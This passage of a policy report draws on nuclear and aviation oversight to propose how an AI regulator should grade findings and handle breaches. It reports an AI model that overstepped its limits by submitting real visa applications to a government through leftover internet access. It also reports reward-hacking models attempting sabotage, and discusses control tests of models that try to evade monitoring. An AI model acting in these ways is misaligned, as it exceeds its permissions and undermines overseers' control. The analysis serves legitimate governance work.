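| Other plants with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more | E = 100 gives 450; E = 400 gives 600 |
| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days | A factory making 500 tonnes of 4% fuel a year (E = 800) gets 420 |

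The ceiling cannot be set below 450 days, though the agency may inspect for fewer. This minimum matters only for plants below 225 effective kilograms, where the formula would otherwise give a lower ceiling.

Because of the square root, four times as much plutonium allows only twice as much inspection. The time available per kilogram falls from 1.5 person-days to 0.75, although inspectors at both plants are trying to detect the loss of the same 8 kilograms. The formula keeps large plants from being inspected constantly, but it also makes the agency rely more on seals, cameras and instruments.

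A similar cap for data centres would involve the same compromise. Inspectors need 230 checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from a site with 100,000. At a site with a million chips, they would need 2,300 checks for the same chance of noticing that loss. A square-root rule would allow only about 730, which would reduce their chance to about 52%. Before setting the cap in an AI treaty, negotiators should therefore decide how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect.

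The nuclear cap doesn't apply to "special inspections", which the agency may seek if it thinks a government's information is inadequate. These can include places that routine inspectors may not visit. The agency has to consult the government first and needs its agreement for the wider access, but the agency's board can call for urgent action while a dispute continues. The agency may also carry out some of its routine inspections without warning.

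### Exemptions and significance bands in nuclear safety

Nuclear safety regulators follow a "graded approach", applying requirements in proportion to risk. A dentist may only have to register an X-ray machine and have it checked, whereas a reactor needs years of review. Regulators can also grade requirements within a single plant. A broad set of changes that the NRC proposed in September 2026 would apply a more graded approach to earthquake design (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

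Regulators can completely exempt the activities that pose the smallest risks. The IAEA's basic standards for radiation protection allow this if an activity is unlikely to give anyone more than about 10 microsieverts of radiation a year. The average person receives about that much from natural sources every day and a half, or roughly 2,400 microsieverts a year. Many household smoke detectors, for example, contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium, but their owners don't need a licence or an inspector.

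Reactors are far above that level, but most things that go wrong at a reactor are still unimportant. The NRC gives each inspection finding a colour. For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage in a year | Usual response |
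|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator corrects the fault under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection looks at the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The NRC examines the whole plant's performance |

Suppose that losing a backup generator for a full year would raise a reactor's chance of core damage that year by 2 in 10,000. If the generator is broken for 30 days before anyone notices, the added chance is 30/365 of that, or about 16 in a million, and the NRC rates the finding yellow. A three-day failure would be white, and a one-day failure green. The operator made the same mistake in each case, but the NRC's response depends on how much danger it caused.

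Some faults are too small to get a colour. Inspectors first decide whether a fault is a "performance deficiency", meaning that the operator broke a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that since 18 May the NRC has used more specific tests to identify minor deficiencies, which do not become findings and receive no further evaluation. For example, a fault in a safety system is minor if the system could still do its job without repairs or special measures. If the system could do its job only after repairs, the fault is a green finding.

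Inspectors who disagree about how to classify a deficiency take the question to a review board, and a senior official at headquarters has to approve any departure from the guidance. This makes it harder for a strict inspector to treat a trivial fault as serious, or for a lenient inspector to treat a serious fault as trivial.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, operators must still correct every breach of the rules, including those that inspectors no longer write up. The NRC is also reducing its baseline inspection hours by 38%, from 2,018 a year to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. A regulator can adopt the screening without cutting hours so much, since inspectors could spend the time they save on more serious matters.

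### The backfit rule

Operators also need protection from a regulator that keeps changing its demands. A company may spend billions of dollars on a reactor that meets every requirement, and the regulator may then demand different pipes. The NRC calls a new demand on an existing plant a backfit. The US federal regulation *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines the term to include changes to procedures and organisation as well as equipment, even when the demand results only from a new interpretation of an old rule.

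The NRC may normally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and if that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Officials have to put their analysis in writing. They consider, for example, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work and whether a more complicated plant might be less safe.

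The test does not apply if the plant is breaking its licence or an existing rule, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. In those cases the NRC must explain its reasons but does not have to show that the benefits exceed the costs. In an emergency it may act first and write the explanation afterwards.

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators in case they lost all power, and treated this as necessary for adequate protection. NRC staff later proposed filters on the emergency vents of some reactors. The costs exceeded the benefits that staff could quantify, and the NRC did not require the filters. Whether the NRC requires a change can therefore depend on whether officials describe it as necessary or only as a substantial improvement.

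The backfit rule would suit AI data centres fairly well. Suppose engineers perfect a device for network cables that can reveal undeclared training. Installing it during construction might be cheap, but adding it to a running site with 100,000 chips could interrupt service for millions of people. The regulator should have to show that the better detection is worth the disruption, and it could let low-risk sites wait until they next replace their hardware.

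The rule is less suitable for models, because researchers still find new dangers and ways to test for them every few months. A full cost analysis of each new test might take longer than the model stays in use. It would be better to let the regulator quickly impose a temporary requirement that expires after perhaps six months unless officials complete the analysis. To avoid some disruption, a developer could also meet the requirement with its next model, unless the current one was dangerous enough to need immediate changes.

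### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A regulator can also interfere less by writing performance-based rules, which set the required result and leave the method to the operator, rather than prescriptive rules, which specify the method.

American fire rules for nuclear reactors let plants either take specified precautions or show by analysis that they meet a safety goal. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables, including cables for safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then wrote rules to stop one fire from disabling both a safety system and its backup. One way to comply is to separate their cables by more than 20 feet, with nothing flammable in between, and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishers. Since 2004 plants have had a performance-based alternative,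 in which their engineers analyse how fires could start and spread and show that the reactor could still shut down safely.

An inspector can check the 20-foot rule with a tape measure, but the rule may require expensive work where a fire is very unlikely to start. The performance-based rule avoids that waste, but both the plant and the regulator need specialists who understand the calculations. A small operator without such specialists may well prefer the 20-foot rule.

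The NRC has been moving towards performance-based rules. It proposed Part 53, an optional set of rules for licensing new plants, which NRC documents describe as "technology-inclusive, risk-informed, performance-based". Power Magazine reports that further proposed changes would add alternatives to prescriptive requirements. Even under the backfit rule, a plant with two ways to reach adequate protection can ordinarily choose between them.

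In AI, prescriptive rules suit verification best. If the United States and China count chips differently, they may argue for months about a discrepancy that comes only from their methods. The treaty or its technical annexes should fix the format of inventories, the method for calculating a model's hash, and the deadline for reporting that chips have been moved.

Performance-based rules suit most safety work because developers' methods change quickly and developers understand them better than officials do. To protect model weights, for example, a prescriptive rule might limit how much data can leave a server each hour, while a performance-based rule might require that hired attackers with the time and money of a serious criminal group fail to copy the weights. The developer could meet the performance-based rule with a data limit or a more effective measure.

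A performance-based rule needs a measurable result, so it can't yet cover whether a model will stay under human control. Process requirements have to fill this gap, but they can easily become prescriptive in practice if officials reject any safety case that doesn't follow their preferred template.

### An equivalent for AI

An AI agreement could combine several of these devices in one clause: "The agency shall request only the information it needs to verify an agreed limit or assess a serious danger to other countries. Its inspectors shall not operate a developer's systems, direct its staff, or make findings on unrelated matters." National regulators would have a wider remit but could judge how serious a matter is in the same way.

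Officials could first ask whether a matter might affect control of a covered model, its weights or a large stock of chips, or might hide a breach of an agreed limit. If not, it would be outside the regulator's remit. If so, it would be minor unless a protection had actually failed. A failure would be critical if serious harm could spread before the national regulator could stop it, and serious otherwise. A suspected breach of a treaty limit would also be critical, since other countries might not trust the national regulator to investigate it.

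| Matter | Level | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared large training run | Critical | It may breach a treaty limit, perhaps with the government's help | International inspectors visit at once, outside any cap on routine inspections |
| Stolen weights | Critical | The thieves can copy the model and use it anywhere | The developer tells its national regulator within hours, and the regulator warns other countries |
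| Failed control test | Serious | A protection failed, though only in a test | The national regulator delays release or wider use until the developer fixes the fault and repeats the test |
| Late form | Minor | The delay alone has not made anything more dangerous | The national regulator sends a reminder, and the developer records the delay |
| Change of office software | Outside the remit | It has no connection with the model or the chips | None, and the developer need not report it |

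The details could change which level each of these matters belongs to. For example, a developer's new word processor doesn't concern the regulator, but a new login system does if it protects the model's weights. The developer should then have to show that the weights are still secure, but not justify the rest of its software.

A late form should count as minor only if the delay is harmless. If a chip inventory is two days late, the office was probably busy. But under a treaty with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a month's delay might conceal that 1,000 missing H100s have already been used to exceed the limit. The agreement could treat a delay of up to a week as minor and require an inspection after two weeks. Repeated short delays should also count as more than minor, because a company could otherwise use them to hide a violation.

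A control test checks whether a developer's monitoring and restrictions would contain a model that tried to get around them. The regulator should treat a failed test as critical if the model is already running thousands of agents inside the company. But developers also deliberately attack early versions of their protections to find weaknesses, and a failure at that stage is a sign that the testing is useful. If every such failure brought an official investigation, companies would choose easier tests. The regulator should therefore respond only when the developer uses the failed protection or is about to.

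Any theft of model weights should prompt an immediate warning, whoever is to blame. The NRC's two conditions for a performance deficiency would work well for deciding separately whether to issue a finding against the developer. A company that ignored a known weakness could have prevented the theft, but one that met every requirement and lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service perhaps could not.

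The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department in 2026 might fall in the middle of the scale, because a protection had failed but the harm was small and could not easily spread. The matter would be serious, so American officials would handle it without international inspectors.

### What could replace the nuclear risk figures

These AI levels depend on judgement, whereas the NRC's main colour bands are based on calculated risks. Reactor engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often pumps and generators fail, then combine those rates in a model of the whole plant. Frontier models have no comparable record because companies replace them too quickly. Unlike a pump, a capable model may also search for gaps in its restrictions.

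Testing can supply some of the missing figures. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, that limit would be about 1 in 1,000. If the model's agents then carried out a million tasks a day, there could still be almost 1,000 failures a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests, and even that would be reassuring only if the model behaved the same way in ordinary use as in tests.

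A more practical substitute is to count the protections that still work, as the NRC already does in some cases. Morgan Lewis notes that when a valve that should seal the reactor's containment fails, the NRC rates the finding green if another valve on the same pipe works and the escape routes are otherwise sound. An AI regulator could treat a failure as less serious if two other protections would have stopped the model, and as critical if none would. It should count protections that share a weakness as one, since two monitoring systems built on the same model, for instance, may both fail to detect the same trick.

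The regulator could then adjust the level for the model's tested capabilities, the number of copies running, how long the fault lasted, and whether anyone could undo the harm. It would not need to claim that these factors yield a precise probability. The NRC judges findings about security and emergency planning without estimating the risk of core damage.

For treaty limits, the amount of computation is a more objective measure of how serious a suspected violation is. If outside evidence suggests that a training run exceeded the limit by 50%, the regulator should first ask for the developer's records, because outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by more than that. If the evidence suggests that a run used ten times the limit, inspectors should go to the site immediately.

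## How regulators come to control too much detail, or too little

Limits on a regulator help only if officials can tell which details matter. American officials misjudged which ones did before the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

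President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that companies and officials had come to treat compliance with narrow rules as if it were safety. It warned that meeting a government regulation "does not guarantee safety". The operators' training, for example, had met the NRC's rules, but the commseissioners called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

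The relief valve hadn't received close attention because it wasn't classed as "safety-related", the category to which the NRC applied its strictest rules. It was left out because a second valve behind it could close the same pipe, and the second valve was left out because the relief valve stood in front of it. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

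After the Three Mile Island accident, Kemeny's commission recommended strict government standards and asked the nuclear industry to set and police higher standards of its own. Later in 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still sends experts to assess their plants. The accident is therefore poor evidence for deregulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had enormously detailed rules but paid too little attention to the people in the control room, which shows that a regulator can control some things in too much detail while neglecting others.

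### What regulation added to the cost of reactors

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), blames the decline of American reactor building on NRC officials who guarded against "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

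Regulation may not be the reason American power companies built so few nuclear reactors. They were already cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only the two at Vogtle in Georgia, for about $35 billion instead of the $14 billion first expected. The owners of the other 12 either never started building or gave up.

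Regulation can still raise a company's costs after it has its licence. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT examined five decades of American nuclear construction data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But regulation can itself raise soft costs, so the two are hard to separate. If officials change a requirement halfway through construction, hundreds of workers may have to wait for new drawings, and their wages will be recorded as labour costs.

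Comparisons between countries have similar problems. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in 2016 that reactor costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that their figures left out interest during construction and so understated the cost of long delays. South Korea's low costs also came with fraud. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

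Regulation probably added a good deal to the cost of American nuclear plants, especially those that were half built when the rules changed after 1979. Poor management and unfinished designs also raised costs, and nobody has convincingly isolated regulation's share. The main lesson for an AI regulator is that changing a requirement late costs far more than setting it early.

### How small demands accumulate

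Britain has better evidence of how officials come to control too much detail. In 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that individual inspectors may concentrate on minor points without considering the effect on the whole project, and that their superiors often don't hear of it in time to correct them.

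The taskforce's clearest example is a radiation target. British safety policy treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The usual model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert of exposure adds 5% to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, and that tiny doses carry a proportionate risk. Dividing one figure by the other gives the target for people outside a nuclear site:

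0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, 135 times as much. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts.

The regulator meant this figure to mark the point where its inspectors would stop pressing for improvements. Companies and inspectors came to treat it as a goal that every design should reach, so it increased the regulator's demands instead of limiting them. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

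Good practice can become stricter in the same way. When Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design, some inspectors objected to the position of its fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a different type of plant. One alternative would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much time and expense. The company also added costly air filters, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

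Companies cause some of this themselves. One told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing because it thought the regulator would disapprove, but the regulator said nobody had asked it about this. By contrast, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million.

Fingleton's terms of reference called for faster and cheaper delivery. He did not publish the evidence behind the case studies, so outsiders can't easily check them. The case studies show convincingly how waste arises, but not how much of Britain's high construction costs it explains. Flamanville 3, a French reactor of the type now under construction at Hinkley Point in England, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget under a different regulator.

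Ministers accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle in November 2025, and in March 2026 they promised to carry them out by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) sets out plans for a new Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators, and an expert panel to decide what "broadly acceptable" should mean. Ministers kept the legal dose limits and the usual model of radiation risk. The law requires a company to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Fingleton wanted to replace this test with ordinary proportionality, but ministers proposed only to define it.

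### The American reforms and the argument about independence

Trump's order goes further than the British plan. It requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, reconsider the usual model of radiation risk, and make it harder for officials to demand design changes once construction has started. The NRC was to finish rewriting its rules by 23 November 2026.

In March NRC officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They finished some of the work in time. A rule completed in October lets companies use test data from military and Energy Department reactors, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Under another rule, hearings on disputed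 licences start during the technical review, and most are meant to finish within about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). In November the NRC also limited its independent committee of reactor experts to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

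The NRC's most important rules are late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of September, the NRC planned to complete its rules on licensing, oversight and radiation protection in February and March 2027. The main licensing proposal is 553 pages long, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), and the public had about six and a half weeks to comment on it.

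Opponents fear that the reforms will subordinate the NRC to the government's energy policy. Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but in 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island still found traces of the "old promotional philosophy" in its work. The 2025 order makes facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission and requires the agency to rewrite its rules with White House officials. Three weeks after signing it, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. The Common Dreams opinion article *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) argues that pressure to expand nuclear power is already weakening radiation protection for workers and nearby communities.

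The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has replied that independence does not mean isolation, and that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026). That is a fair defence of the hearing rule, which does not change the safety standards. It is less convincing about the dismissal, because a commissioner who can be fired for an unwelcome vote may hesitate to delay a reactor the president wants.

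Britain faces a milder version of the problem. Ministers intend to give the nuclear regulator a duty to further growth, climate and security goals. Fingleton considered moving the regulator under the energy ministry, but some people feared this would make it less independent, and he made no recommendation.

A government can reduce unnecessary detail in regulation without weakening the regulator's independence. It can publish the level of risk it will accept and require officials to justify costly demands, then let those officials decide individual cases. If ministers can remove these officials, companies have reason to lobby ministers instead of improving their safety evidence.

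### Leaving the checks to Boeing

Regulators controlled too little detail in the Boeing 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

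The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do certification work for it, since it could not afford enough engineers to check everything itself. On the 737 MAX, it eventually left most of the certification plans to Boeing's staff. An early version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not know about the increase. Based on the earlier version, they had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

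Boeing's certification staff also had divided loyalties. Congressional investigators later disclosed that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey had reported undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

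Delegation had worked tolerably for decades, so the crashes don't prove officials should do every check themselves. The FAA's mistake was losing track of a design change that should have led it to reconsider its earlier decisions. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required it to review the assumptions behind safety-critical systems.

### What companies report about their own AI research

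Frontier AI developers have even more freedom to assess themselves than Boeing had. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover, among other dangers, the possibility that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control of it. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

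METR, the evaluation group, judged in November that this report had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the gain probably came from AI's help with the research. Five days after that assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited its expectations for future models rather than its observations.

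METR had also criticised Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all the work itself. METR also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's, and expected the company to revise the published text.

Anthropic may not have misled anyone on purpose. The August report covered the period to mid-July, METR's estimate was for October, and the speed of research is not quite the same as the speed at which models improve. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that Anthropic also disclosed a good deal that it could have kept quiet. But a regulator that relied on the August report would have underestimated one of the most serious risks. It would have learned more from outsiders with access to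 the data, and that access depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A regulator would need a legal right to see such evidence and a secure way to handle it.

### Why "minor" is harder to define for AI

An engineer can often use a reactor part's size and position to judge how much harm it could do, but in AI a single setting can matter more than a whole building. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications to the State Department could reach the real internet only because its practice task left it connected. A reviewer who saw that setting on a list of hundreds might well have called it a technicality.

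Anthropic made a larger slip with the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million conversations between contractors and the models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026), or about 400,000 a day. An inspector who tested the public service would have found the filters working.

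Small changes in training instructions can also have large effects on a model's behaviour. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and the model then behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by attempting sabotage. When they changed the instructions, by as little as a sentence, to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Every copy of the finished model would share the resulting behaviour.

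A regulator should therefore classify a change by what it could affect. Each developer could keep a list of critical settings, such as those that control internet access, filters, permissions, logs and the scoring of training tasks. The developer would record and test every change to these settings, but report a change only if a protection had failed. It could change everything else freely. But the list could omit something important, as the "safety-related" label did at Three Mile Island, so inspectors should also examine a few unlisted settings chosen at random.

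Detailed rules can go out of date before regulators revise them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy for its models by August. A rule that named those tests would have forced developers to keep running them. The NRC took almost seven months to turn its proposal on military and Energy Department test data into a final rule, even with a presidential deadline. An AI regulator could therefore put an expiry date on every technical requirement, not only on temporary ones.

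Detailed rules also tend to favour large companies. If compliance takes 50 people, a developer with 5,000 employees uses 1% of its staff and one with 100 uses half. Fingleton found that British rules written for large reactors made it harder to approve small ones, and that their complexity could deter new companies. The expense matters less for frontier AI, because a company above a high compute threshold has already spent heavily on training. The greater risk is that smaller companies will copy the largest developer. If officials treat its methods as good practice, a smaller company with a safer but unfamiliar design may have to defend it, as Hitachi-GE defended its fuel pool.

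### Signs that an overseer could look for

A parliament's auditors or a team of international reviewers could watch for the following signs in a national AI regulator. The same signs would apply to the international body's own inspectors.

| What to examine | Sign of too much detail | Sign of too little control |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Most staff time goes on findings with no safety consequence | Outside testers keep finding serious faults that inspectors missed |
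| Incidents | Serious reports get lost among hundreds of trivial ones | Officials first learn of serious incidents from the press or the victims |
| Requirements | Targets tighten although estimates of the risk have not changed | Requirements stay the same after an incident shows that they are inadequate |
| Disputes | Companies obey demands they think useless because arguing costs more | Officials have never delayed a release or rejected a company's evidence |
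| Evidence | Safety documents grow longer, but the engineers don't use them | Officials see the company's summary and cannot get the data behind it |
| Changes | Developers postpone safety improvements to avoid a new review | The company alone decides which changes are minor |

Any one of these signs can mislead. A regulator that catches faults early will record many harmless ones, so a high share of findings with no safety consequence is a problem mainly if inspectors spend most of their time on those findings. If a regulator has never delayed a release, the companies it oversees may be unusually careful, though this becomes hard to believe after dozens of releases.

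Incidents that outsiders discover can help an overseer estimate how many the regulator never hears about. Suppose developers report 30 serious incidents in a year. Journalists, victims and other companies independently discover 10, including 6 that developers had already reported. If developers reported the same share of all incidents, 60%, the true total is roughly 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The estimate will probably be too low if developers hide the incidents that outsiders are least likely to notice, such as those inside their own networks.

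An overseer can also find problems by surveying staff. A Boeing survey revealed pressure on the company's certification engineers two years before the first 737 MAX crash. An AI regulator could run a similar anonymous survey each year, asking developers' safety teams and its own inspectors which checks they would drop and which dangers nobody is checking for.

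## Responding to violations, accidents and emergencies

Overseers can give a weak regulator a year or two to improve, but they must respond faster when inspectors catch a government breaking a limit or a company loses control of an AI agent. In nuclear practice, violations go to a political body that can punish the country responsible, while warnings of accidents go directly to the countries that might be harmed.

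### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out what happens after inspectors find a violation. They report it to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the country has failed to comply, tells it to remedy the violation, and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board may take these last steps together or one at a time, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains, so governments can delay the report while they negotiate.

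The Board can penalize a country by cutting off the agency's technical help and asking for the return of equipment the agency supplied. It can also recommend suspending the country's rights as a member, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which all members sit. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that, beyond these limited measures, the agency can inspect and weigh evidence but has no authority to intervene directly.

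### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

North Korea gave the IAEA its first full declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 it also refused a formal demand for a special inspection, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). On 1 April the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

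The Council took 40 days to respond. On 11 May it voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, according to a United Nations account. North Korea had meanwhile given notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice a day before it was due to leave.

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had produced. The Board cut off all technical aid except medical aid on 10 June. Three days later North Korea left the agency.

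Talks with the United States ended the crisis. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for a promise of modern reactors and deliveries of fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for eight years to monitor the freeze. In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a separate programme for enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped in December, and by the end of that month North Korea had begun cutting the agency's seals and had ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

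The Board reported North Korea to the Council again that February. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after the country had tested a bomb and thirteen and a half years after the Board's first report.

The inspectors in North Korea did well with the material they could see. They noticed the discrepancy within months, and the plutonium plants stayed idle while they watched. But they did not find the enrichment programme, and governments had no good way to respond to a country that wanted a bomb more than the benefits of membership. Inspectors also lost access soon after both attempts at pressure, the loss of aid in 1994 and of oil in 2002. North Korea may have wanted them gone anyway, but an AI treaty should avoid penalties that give a violator a reason to end inspections.

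### Iran, to December 2026

Pressure worked better on Iran for a time. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 over the secret programme that an opposition group had exposed in 2002, and the Council imposed sanctions. These helped bring about a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits.

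On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. They have never seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

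Before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven times the 25 kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to do so for almost eighteen months.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss them while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle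 keeps inspectors out. Iran still has a legal duty to account for the uranium, but after being bombed twice, it has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings will help its attackers choose their next targets.

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Security Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

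The 2015 Iran deal included a way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into force. Russia and China called the move invalid. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The snapback could formally restore the sanctions but could not make Russia and China apply them.

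Verification did give governments a common set of facts. Brundage observed during the fighting, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, yet the country was still bombed. Inspectors could measure enrichment but could not determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed on that question. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but expects it to have a similar gap. Its inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

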